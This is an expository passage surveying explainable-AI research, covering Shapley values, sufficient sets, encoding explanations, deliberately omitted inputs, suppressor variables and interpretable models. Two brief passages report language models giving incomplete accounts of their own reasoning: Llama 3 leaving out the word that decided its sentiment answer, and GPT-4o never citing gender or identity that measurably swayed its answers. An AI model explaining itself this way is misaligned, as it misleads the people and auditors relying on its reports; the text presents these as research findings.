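Even a proof of sufficiency depends on which values the hidden inputs may take. Bassan and colleagues and Refaeli and colleagues allow only values within a limited distance of the actual ones. That makes sense for the brightness of a pixel. For the loan, any distance below 1 would allow only the applicant's own file, so even a blank letter would count as sufficient. Allowing every combination of values can require too many inputs, because it includes impossible files. If everyone without a credit history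 has low savings, then $N$ alone guarantees a denial in practice, but the strict definition still requires $L$. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a version that checks only a sample of cases, which is much faster but guarantees sufficiency only for those cases.

### When Shapley values disagree with sufficient sets

An input that belongs to none of the minimal sufficient sets is *irrelevant* to the decision, meaning that no smallest change that reverses the decision involves it. Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. They proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that this happens for yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many inputs. The loan model isn't an example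 of this, because all three of its inputs are relevant to her denial.

*Explainability is Not a Game* gives an example in which a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. For honours students, the model always predicts 1. For other students, it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from an urban home, 4 if they study arts but don't come from an urban home, and 0 if they don't study arts. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, the model predicts 1, and only her honours status matters. If she weren't an honours student, the prediction would be 0, and as long as she is one, changing the other inputs makes no difference.

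Her Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for the urban home and −0.5 for science. The expected number falls from 1.42 to 1 if honours status becomes known first, but rises from 0.5 to 1 if it becomes known last. Honours status has a value of 0 because the rises and falls cancel exactly over the six possible orders.

Suppose the model predicted 3 and 2 activities for the arts students instead of 7 and 4. Its predictions for honours students would stay the same, but the Shapley value of her honours status would rise from 0 to 0.28, making it the most important input.

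*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) addresses the objection that nobody would build such a model by examining two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for telling whether a fruit is ripe. At least one irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 19.7% of all possible cases for the disease tree and about 17% for the fruit tree. The paper also responds to the objection that a different reference point would solve the problem, reporting that fixed reference points made it worse in initial experiments.

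A better objection is that Shapley values and sufficient sets measure different things. For someone who doesn't know that the college's student is an honours student, learning that she studies science lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 0.5, so the arithmetic is right. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that people read the scores as a measure of importance for *this* prediction, so the ranking misleads them. This seems right for the student, who would conclude that her degree mattered and her honours status didn't.

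Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its contributions to discoveries in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour. That is fair, but a record of useful discoveries is some evidence that SHAP's scores are often roughly right.

The critics have since narrowed their complaint. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem entirely to the model's average output $v(S)$, the quantity that goes into the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces that average with a simpler $v(S)$, which is 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The student's honours status then scores 1 and every other input scores 0. In the loan example, the missed payment scores 2/3 and every other input scores 1/6, the same values as when the lender measures from the clean file.

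It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs from SHAP with those from an approximation of the new scores on 11 datasets, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the two are essentially uncorrelated, but the average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and fell to 0 only for images of handwritten digits.

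### Enough for the model, meaningless to people

All of these tests compare an explanation with the model, so an explanation can pass them and still make no sense. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found an example in the image classifiers of the time, described in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Step by step, they blanked out the pixels that the classifier depended on least, until only 5% were left.

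On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network ResNet18 classified 95.2% of the whole images correctly. It still got 94.8% right with only the chosen 5% of pixels, but did no better than guessing with a random 5%. Four people who saw the chosen pixels got 19% right, compared with about 94% for people who see the whole images. On ImageNet, a larger collection, another network needed on average only 9% of an image to be at least 90% confident, and many of those pixels lay along the border. In a photo of a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table.

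Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*. To test whether it was a side effect of feeding the networks such unnatural images, they trained new networks on only the chosen pixels. These networks classified 95% of the test images correctly when those images were also reduced to the chosen pixels. Networks trained and tested on random pixels got 51% right. The chosen pixels therefore contained information about the class, even though people couldn't see it.

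These were convolutional networks from the 2010s, and the percentages don't carry over to current models. Even then, combining several networks or hiding random pixels during training made the sufficient sets larger. But the smallest explanation shouldn't be treated as the best one, because images that the networks got wrong had smaller sufficient sets than images they got right. The sets were also specific to one network. When a second ResNet18, trained on the same data, was given the pixels chosen for the first, its accuracy was only 26%. An auditor who wants to test an explanation therefore needs the model that made the decision.

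The pixels shown from the pizza photo are enough for the network to label it a pizza, and an engineer could learn from them that the network relies on plates and tables. But they don't give people a reason to believe that the photo shows a pizza. Similarly, the lender's tests can show that a missed payment is enough for this model to deny a loan, but they can't show that it should be enough.

The retrained networks may have succeeded for another reason. The original network had seen each whole image, and the procedure kept the pixels that best supported its predicted class. The positions of those pixels could therefore have revealed the class, whatever their colours were.

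## Checking what the choice of shown inputs hides

If the position of a pixel can reveal the class, a display can predict the output well even when the values it shows contain little information about it. An example with three fair coins demonstrates this.

Call the coins $x_1$, $x_2$ and $c$. The output copies $x_1$ if $c = 1$ and $x_2$ if $c = 0$, and the explanation shows only the copied coin. There are four equally likely cases with $x_1 = 1$:

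| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $c$ | Output | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ |

The output is 1 in three of the four cases, so someone who knows only that $x_1 = 1$ should put the chance of a 1 at 75%. But the display shows $x_1$ in only two of them, and the output is 1 in both, so someone who sees "$x_1 = 1$" and knows how the display works can be certain the output is 1. The extra certainty comes from the choice to show $x_1$, which depends on $c$, even though the display never shows $c$.

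The example comes from *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024), by Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, which calls an explanation *encoding* when the choice of inputs reveals information about the output that the shown values don't contain. A reader may wrongly conclude that the hidden inputs don't matter. The display can also be confusing, as in the second and fourth rows of the table, which have the same values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ but different outputs and displays, with nothing shown to explain why.

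The lender's letters can have this problem too. Suppose the lender cites a missed payment if there is one, and low savings otherwise. Our applicant's letter doesn't encode anything, because a missed payment guarantees a denial by itself. But another applicant, with low savings and no credit history, gets a letter that lists only low savings. If the other two marks each have a 50% chance of being present, low savings alone makes a denial 75% likely, yet everyone who gets this letter has been denied. The lender sends it only to people who also lack a credit history, and leaves that out of the letter.

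### Explanations that learn a code

This can happen without anyone intending it. Some explanation methods train two networks together. A *selector* takes the whole case and picks a few inputs, and a *predictor* predicts the output from only those inputs, with the rest blanked out. Training rewards accurate predictions and short selections. Afterwards, the selector can explain a new case in one pass, which is much faster than LIME or SHAP.

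*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the inputs fully determine the output, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the pair of networks that scores best under this training shows at most one input per case. The selector can classify the case itself, then pick the first input for the first class, the second input for the second class and so on. The predictor can then work out the class from which input it received, regardless of that input's value.

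Similarly, the method L2X classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly when limited to a single pixel per image, while a model that saw all 784 pixels classified 97.8% correctly. To find out how much the pixels' values contributed, Jethani and colleagues built a test called EVAL-X, which trains a separate model on randomly chosen pixels. Because the choice of pixels then carries no information about the digit, the model can't learn a code. Given L2X's single pixels, this model was 11.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

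The proposed remedy, REAL-X, builds the same idea into the explanation method. The predictor learns only from random selections, and the selector has to find inputs that let that predictor predict well. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy on the digits and still gave 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

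EVAL-X would also be a good test for the image networks that Carter and colleagues retrained on 5% of the pixels. As Jethani and colleagues point out, retraining a model on selected inputs lets it learn whatever the choice of inputs encodes. A network trained on random sets of pixels would show how much of the 95% accuracy came from the pixels' colours.

Joint training also tends to hide inputs like $c$, which only determine *which other inputs* matter. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. When a patient has chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin (a sign of heart injury) means heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show the relevant image without ever showing the troponin level, since the choice of image already reveals whether the level was abnormal.

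### Defining encoding and scoring it

Puli and colleagues turned the idea into a definition that applies to any method of choosing inputs. Let $v$ be the set of inputs shown, $a$ their values and $y$ the output. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the method chooses to show exactly the set $v$, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some displays that occur with positive probability, $y$ and $E_v$ are dependent given $x_v = a$. In that case

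$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

In the coin example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.75. A method encodes only if the shown values leave open whether it would choose this set, and the choice gives further information about the output. A method that picks inputs by an unrelated coin toss meets only the first condition, so it doesn't encode.

Puli and colleagues describe an explanation free of encoding as "what you see is what you get", meaning that the reader can predict the output from the shown values and ignore how the method chose them. Showing $c$ together with the copied coin meets this standard, because a reader who sees $c$ can already tell which coin will be shown with it. Always showing $x_1$ meets it too, although $x_1$ is a much poorer guide to the output. An explanation can be free of encoding and still be incomplete, as our applicant's letter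 is.

Removal tests can miss encoding entirely. Without the copied coin, the other two don't help predict the output, so the copied coin looks like the only input that mattered. Puli and colleagues proved that in a slightly noisier version of the example, the encoding display gets a perfect score on ROAR and FRESH, two published measures based on removal.

EVAL-X does better, but not well enough. One version of its score is the average logarithm of the probability that its model gives to the actual output. A perfect score is 0, and a fifty-fifty guess earns −0.69. Puli and colleagues proved that no encoding explanation can reach the best possible score. But if the display has to be short, the best score may be out of reach anyway, and then an encoding display can beat an honest one. Their own score, STRIPE-X, therefore subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a multiple of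 the *mutual information* between the output and the choice, given the shown values, which measures how much the choice adds. They set the multiplier to 20 in their experiments. For the three coins, the scores are:

| Display | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the copied coin | 0 | 0 |
| Only the copied coin | −0.29 | −4.60 |
| Always $x_1$ | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | −0.69 |

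If the multiplier is large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. When the two outputs are equally common, any score below −0.69 is a warning sign.

The ranking debatably places always showing $c$ above showing the copied coin. $c$ alone gives no information about the output, and an engineer would probably learn more from the copied coin. Judging by the table, a simple fix is to let the display show a second input.

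Even REAL-X can hide an important input when it is limited to showing one. Puli and colleagues, including Ranganath, who had also worked on REAL-X, tested it with that limit on simulated data where one input determined which of two others mattered. In at least 80% of cases, it showed whichever of the two mattered but hid the input that determined which. On composite pictures of cats and dogs, where a patch of colour determined which animal counted, it showed that animal and hid the patch every time.

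The next test used explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. The model had to classify the sentiment about the movie in 10,000 artificial reviews and pick the words that explained its answer. Each review was a sentence such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". For this example, it picked "hollow" if the review ended with "that is it", and "resplendent" if the ending reversed the adjectives. In over 70% of the reviews, it picked the adjective that described the movie and left out the ending that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

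Llama 3's explanation was incomplete despite an instruction to include all the words it looked at. The prompt also called for as few words as possible, which may have encouraged the omission, and newer models might do better.

Encoding can also occur in methods that don't train a selector. Puli and colleagues constructed an attention-based model in which the most heavily weighted input is always the one that a hidden third input points to. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested heat-map methods on artificial logic problems and looked for information about the answer in the scores of inputs that never mattered. Many methods showed no such leak on many of the problems, but on those that combined AND, OR and XOR, it could happen with every method. (Some graph models go further and give explanations unrelated to their reasoning.)

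### Random values instead of blanks

Training the predictor separately, as REAL-X does, stops it from learning a code but makes its task harder, because it must handle any combination of inputs. *Hide&Seek* (2026), by Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, keeps the joint training and changes what replaces the hidden inputs.

Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of hot chocolate in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. If the method replaces hidden inputs with 0, the two networks can learn to treat a temperature of 0 as meaning "warm". The explanation then leaves out the temperature on every warm day without making the predictions worse, although the temperature matters every day. They call such an input a *switch*, and they proved that joint training with fixed replacements can favour hiding a switch at least as often as its most common setting occurs,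 which is at least half of all cases for a switch that is on half the time.

Hide&Seek replaces hidden inputs with random draws from the values they take in the data, so a fake temperature looks like a real one. It also blends instead of switching inputs on and off. If $m_j$ is the importance of input $j$, between 0 and 1, and $\hat{x}_j$ is the random draw, the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j$$

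This makes the whole system differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods can train both networks at once.

On three artificial datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the switch as important in 100% of cases in the median run. Two older methods with joint training, INVASE and L2X, did so in about 51% and 58% of cases, close to the predicted half. Hide&Seek took about 5 seconds to train and explain the data, while REAL-X took 76 seconds and INVASE took well over an hour.

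Results on more realistic inputs were less impressive. Ellinson and colleagues generated artificial outcomes for customer records from a dataset of 30,000 credit card holders, with age as the switch. Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the important inputs, more than REAL-X or INVASE, but 28% to 39% of the inputs it picked were irrelevant. A lender using it could give applicants reasons that had nothing to do with their denials.

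The guarantee against leaks requires random replacement values that fit the inputs still shown, but Hide&Seek draws each value separately. An unlikely combination could in principle reveal that a value was replaced. This didn't happen to any noticeable extent in tests with correlated inputs, where the method still found the switch more than 99.4% of the time.

A lender that wants to explain its own model has to train these methods on the model's decisions. If it trains them on whether customers repaid, they will show what predicts repayment, which may not be why the model denied a loan.

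### When the provider leaves an input out

A provider can also leave out an influential input on purpose. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used a model for bail decisions to test how much this affects trust.

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how bail works, and showed them the 37 inputs in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants. The students named race and gender most often as inputs that a model shouldn't use. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

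Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, assigned at random. Each explanation was a set of if-then rules that imitated the model and matched its output in 97% to 99% of new cases. The students had to say whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What they saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
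|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender made most of the difference, and the students' written reasons agreed with this. They trusted the model even though they had been warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. There were only about ten people in each group, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is hard to put down to chance. (The participants were students judging a hypothetical deployment, so judges with real cases might react differently.)

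The misleading explanations could match the model so closely because other inputs carry much of the same information as race and gender. In the extreme case, two inputs always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation cites the other, comparing the model's outputs with the explanation's on real cases cannot reveal the difference.

When a denial has several sufficient grounds, the lender can choose which true one to disclose and withhold the others without giving a false reason.

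### Audits that would reveal the omission

One option is to let people ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining students a tool for exploring different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the students' mistake came from what they had been shown, not from a lack of concern.

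An auditor can also change the suspect input, keep everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this idea to language models, comparing the measured effect of each concept in a question with how often the model's explanations cite it. For one question from a test of social bias, the gender and social identity of the people in the question both had large effects on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned either as an influence.

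This audit needs more than one case. Changing our applicant's credit history doesn't change her decision. The eight possible loan files form four pairs that differ only in credit history, and the decision changes only in the pair with low savings and no missed payment. An auditor who looked only at people with missed payments would wrongly conclude that the model ignores credit history.

Changing race alone also won't reveal whether a model infers race from other inputs, such as a postcode. To find out, the auditor has to compare the model's decisions and errors across whole groups of people.

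Separating the effects of two inputs that always occur together requires artificial test cases, but a dishonest provider's model might detect those cases and behave differently on them, as in the attack that hid the use of race from LIME and SHAP. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to score explanations without running the model on unrealistic cases. This makes such deception harder, but it still can't separate inputs that always occur together.

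According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have proved that a provider can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations. An auditor who suspects that inputs were deliberately left out should therefore ask for the deployed model itself and check which inputs it uses.

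## Adding how the inputs were used

An auditor with access to the model can check which inputs it uses. But even a complete and accurate list of inputs and attributions doesn't show how the model used them, and two models that treat an applicant differently can produce the same list.

Suppose the applicant also tries a second lender, whose model adds up a risk score:

$$0.25 + 0.417M + 0.167L + 0.167N$$

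This lender denies the loan if the score is 0.6 or more. (The weights are 5/12 and 1/6, rounded.) If each input is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two lenders compare like this:

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Output for her file | 1 | 1 |
| Average output | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Shapley values of $M$, $L$, $N$ | 0.208, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.208, 0.083, 0.083 |
| Output once she clears $M$ | 1 | 0.583 |
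| Decision then | Deny | Approve |

She would get the same report from both lenders, but clearing the missed payment would win her the loan from only one of them.

The second lender denies exactly those applicants who have a missed payment, because the other two marks together only bring the score to 0.583. Low savings still gets an attribution of 0.083 because the attributions describe the score, not the yes-or-no decision. For the decision, the attributions would be 0.5 for the missed payment and 0 for each of the other two marks. A report should therefore at least state which output its numbers refer to.

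### Values, directions and reference points

The easiest details to add are each input's value and the direction in which it pushed the decision. "Missed payment" already implies both. "Vehicle type 30%", from the insurance supervisors' sample, gives neither, so the customer can't tell whether the car raised or lowered the premium. Heat maps made from absolute gradients also lose the direction, so a bright patch may be evidence against the label.

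The reference point is easier to forget. Google Cloud's documentation page *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions may change significantly when the user switches the baseline, its word for the reference point. Integrated gradients scales each attribution by the input's distance from the reference point, so when the reference point is an all-black image, a black pixel always gets zero, however much the model relies on it. Google Cloud suggests using an all-white image as a second baseline.

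A second reference point would also tell the two lenders apart. Measured from a clean file, the missed payment gets 0.667 at the first lender and 0.417 at the second. But a third lender with the score $0.667M + 0.167L + 0.167N$ would produce the same list as the first when measured from the clean file, and clearing the missed payment would cut her score at the third lender to 0.333. Whichever single reference point a lender picks, some purely additive model will produce the same list.

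### Interactions

In the first lender's model, the effect of one input can depend on another. Learning only about her missed payment raises the model's expected output by 0.375, and learning only about her low savings raises it by 0.125. Learning both raises it by 0.375 rather than 0.5, because the two effects overlap. Learning about her low savings or her lack of credit history alone raises it by 0.125, but learning both raises it by 0.375, which is more than their sum of 0.25. In the second lender's model, the separate gains always add up to the joint gain.

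The first lender could report these numbers for every pair of inputs. With three inputs there are three pairs, but with sixty there are 1,770, and pairs don't capture combinations of three or more. It would be more useful to tell the applicant that a missed payment is enough for a denial, and so is having both low savings and no credit history. That is the lender's whole rule, which fits in a letter only because it is so simple.

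### Inputs that only cancel noise

An input can also matter to a model even if it is unrelated to the outcome the model predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. Age is a *suppressor variable* here, meaning that it carries no information about the outcome on its own but helps the model remove noise from an input that does.

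For example, suppose healthy people have a blood pressure of 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A good model subtracts half the patient's age from their blood pressure and diagnoses the disease if the result is above 110.

| Age | Blood pressure | Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 100 | Healthy |
| 40 | 140 | 120 | Ill |
| 80 | 140 | 100 | Healthy |
| 80 | 160 | 120 | Ill |

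For the healthy 80-year-old, an attribution method will show that age counted strongly against the disease. That is correct about the model, but a doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that old age protects people, or that the model treats it as protective and is therefore broken.

Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that credit suppressors. Removal tests don't catch the problem, because the model does get worse without the age. An auditor can face the same problem with a hiring model that puts weight on gender. The model may be using gender to predict performance or to subtract the effect of gender from some other input, and the attribution looks the same either way. Similarly, an image model might use the pixels of a watermark only to correct for the watermark. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that attributions alone can't distinguish such a model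 from one that relies on the watermark to guess the label.

It is not clear how often this happens. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations built to contain suppressors, but states that its effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields.

One remedy is to ignore the model's weights and measure how each input varies with the model's output. In the example, the result is 100 for healthy people and 120 for ill people at any age, so age gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this to complex models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a weighted sum near the case being explained, as LIME does, and then measures how each input varies with that sum among similar cases in the training data. In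 tests on artificial images of simple shapes in noise, where the relevant pixels were known, PatternLocal consistently credited fewer wrong pixels than other methods. It needs the training data and enough cases close to the one it explains.

But leaving age out makes the display less useful to a reader who wants to know what the model did. They would see that the model classified one patient with a blood pressure of 140 as ill and another as healthy, with nothing to explain the difference. It would be better to keep age and describe its role, for example by adding that 140 is normal at 80.

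### From the model to the data

Researchers also make the doctor's mistake of treating an explanation of a model as evidence about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, for example about what makes hotel guests satisfied. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

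To find out how risky this is, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets with known relationships, trained an accurate model on each and compared the explanations with the truth. They checked whether the explanations gave the right direction for each input's effect and ranked the inputs correctly by importance. The explanations were often reasonable on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between inputs was the main cause. When two inputs carry much of the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either, so their explanations can differ.

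That suggests training several equally accurate models and checking whether their explanations agree. In the simulations, agreement was a good sign that the order of importance was right. Even so, Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means.

### What attributions can't settle

A recipient who only wants to know about the model is less likely to be misled, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how the model would respond if one input changed.

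In a simple example, two models each take a single input $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One outputs $x$ and the other outputs $1 - x$. At $x = 0.5$, both output 0.5, which is also each model's average output. SHAP gives the input the difference between the output and the average, which is zero for both models. But raising $x$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a reader who took zero to mean "no effect" would be wrong about both.

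The theorem extends this to any method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the output and the average output at the reference point. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

Suppose a reader uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising this input raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Let the *specificity* be the reader's worst success rate over all models for which the first hypothesis holds, and the *sensitivity* the worst rate over those for which the second holds. Then

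$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

The input must also be able to vary around its actual value, and the reference point must include values further away. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the case and to vary freely elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The proof uses this flexibility to fix the model's behaviour near the case, then adjust it far away until the attribution equals the chosen number, whatever that is.

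(The loan models have only yes-or-no inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although the two lenders have the same problem.)

This worst-case result shows that the reader will fail on some models, but real models might not be among them. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing the input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

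The theorem does not rule out every way of learning how a model uses its inputs. If the model is linear, attributions do identify it, and a gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change to the input. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and look at the output.

### How simple the model is near the case

How much an explanation reveals also depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. Suppose the applicant in the loan example knows that the first lender applies some yes-or-no rule to her three inputs, and that it denied her. There are 128 such rules. If the lender names only the input with the highest Shapley value, 28 rules remain, and under 26 of them she would get the loan by clearing the missed payment. The lender's actual rule is one of the other two, so she would be wrong to expect this. If the lender sends all three Shapley values, only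 its actual rule remains. But if she doesn't know that the output is always 0 or 1, the second lender's formula also fits, as do infinitely many others.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this way of counting into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models the recipient considers possible that give the known output for the case, and let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ be those that would also give the same explanation. Take a random sample $S$ of other cases. The explanation is *informative* if

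$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out at least one pattern of outputs on the sample that was possible before. This is a very weak requirement, but common explanations still fail to meet it when the model can be arbitrarily complex.

SHAP, for example, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its values for a case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one input value with the case. A deep enough tree can carve out a tiny region around each sampled case, so it can produce any outputs on a finite sample and still have the outputs at those points that a given explanation requires. Seeing the explanations for any finite number of applicants doesn't help. The result holds even for models that only add up a separate function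 of each input, which are usually the easiest for SHAP to explain, if those functions can be arbitrarily jagged.

Limiting the tree's depth makes SHAP informative. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight different outputs, so it can't fit every pattern. Similarly, gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general but informative if the recipient knows that the slope can't change quickly.

Another kind of explanation, an *anchor*, is a rule such as "income below 20,000 and debt above 5,000", with a figure for how often cases that satisfy it get the same decision. If the figure is 100%, the anchor is informative however deep the tree is, because every case in the region it covers gets the same decision, but a figure of 99% is not enough. This is a good reason to prefer a proven guarantee to a ranking.

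Günther and colleagues require the recipient to rule models out with certainty. Someone who only thinks jagged models are unlikely, perhaps because no bank would use a model designed to be jagged around the people who ask about it, may still learn something from an explanation. The researchers leave that case to future work, and accept that explanations can be useful for debugging. But an applicant can't know how jagged the lender's model is unless the lender tells her.

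### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If explanations are reliable only for simple models, a lender could use a simple model in the first place. Rudin (2018) had already argued for this on other grounds in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

One of them is that a heat map shows where a network looks and not what it does there. Rudin's example is a photo of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Someone who saw only the map for the correct label would probably find it convincing, yet it is no better as an explanation of the husky than of the flute. (Edges tend to light up whatever the label, which is part of the reason.)

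Rudin also argues that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If a simplified copy agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a person can't tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

Rudin disputes the usual defence of complex models, that they are more accurate. She calls this a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as criminal records or loan files. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of them, most defendants' forms will contain at least one error. A machine-learning program found a model with three rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23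 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Rudin proposes banning the deployment of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), describes a version that puts the burden of proof on the organisation deploying the model, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely be used for such decisions.

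Gjølbye and colleagues point out that self-explaining models often perform worse than conventional ones and usually require complete retraining. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expertise, but thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when a flawed decision could ruin someone's life. The accuracy argument is strongest for loans and bail. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains for images, and that interpretability is harder to define there.

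Haufe and colleagues object that simple models need interpretation too. The blood pressure model is a single subtraction, but a reader can still wrongly conclude from it that age protects people. To interpret the model's weights correctly, a reader has to know how the inputs are related in the data.

The claim that explanations must be wrong also goes too far for explanations of a single decision. "A missed payment is enough for a denial, whatever else is in the file" is exactly true of the first lender's model and much shorter than the full rule. An interpretable model makes a full explanation possible, but it doesn't require anyone to provide one. The first lender's model is about as interpretable as a model can be, and the lender still sent a two-word letter.

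### Explanation Cards

Lenders and hospitals that keep their complex models can instead report the limits of each explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider attach a card to each explanation. The card would contain the results of extra checks on the model and instructions for what the reader may conclude.

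Their SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. Without it, a doctor who sees a plot in which older patients have higher SHAP values for age might wrongly conclude that the model would rate this patient as a higher risk if he were older. In one of their examples, the SHAP values rise with age, but the patient's predicted risk falls when only his age increases, because the SHAP values of his other inputs also change.

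The card first gives the result: the model classifies the patient as sick, with a score of 0.565, where any positive score means sick and a higher one means the model is more certain. It then describes the group of similar patients for which the rest of the card holds:

- male, aged 29 to 62
- resting blood pressure 112 to 160, cholesterol 157 to 325
- fasting blood sugar below 120, maximum heart rate 120 to 202
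- two measurements from a heart trace (ST depression and ST slope) within stated limits

A plot for each input appears below this. In the plot for age, a red dot marks the patient's SHAP value and blue dots mark those of his neighbours. A blue line shows the trend, and two dotted lines show the largest and smallest change in the prediction when age varies. The doctor also sees a note that the dots and the blue line roughly reflect how age affects the prediction for these patients. The plot can be read this way because the dotted lines are close together here.

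To make the card, the provider follows these steps:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to this one. The ranges of their inputs define the group.
2. Compute the SHAP values of all of them and fit the trend line for each input.
3. For each patient $i$, vary input $j$ across the group's range and keep the other inputs fixed. Shift the resulting curve so that it passes through the patient's own SHAP value $\Phi_j(x_i)$:

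$$c_i(t) = f(x_i \text{ with input } j \text{ set to } t) - f(x_i) + \Phi_j(x_i)$$

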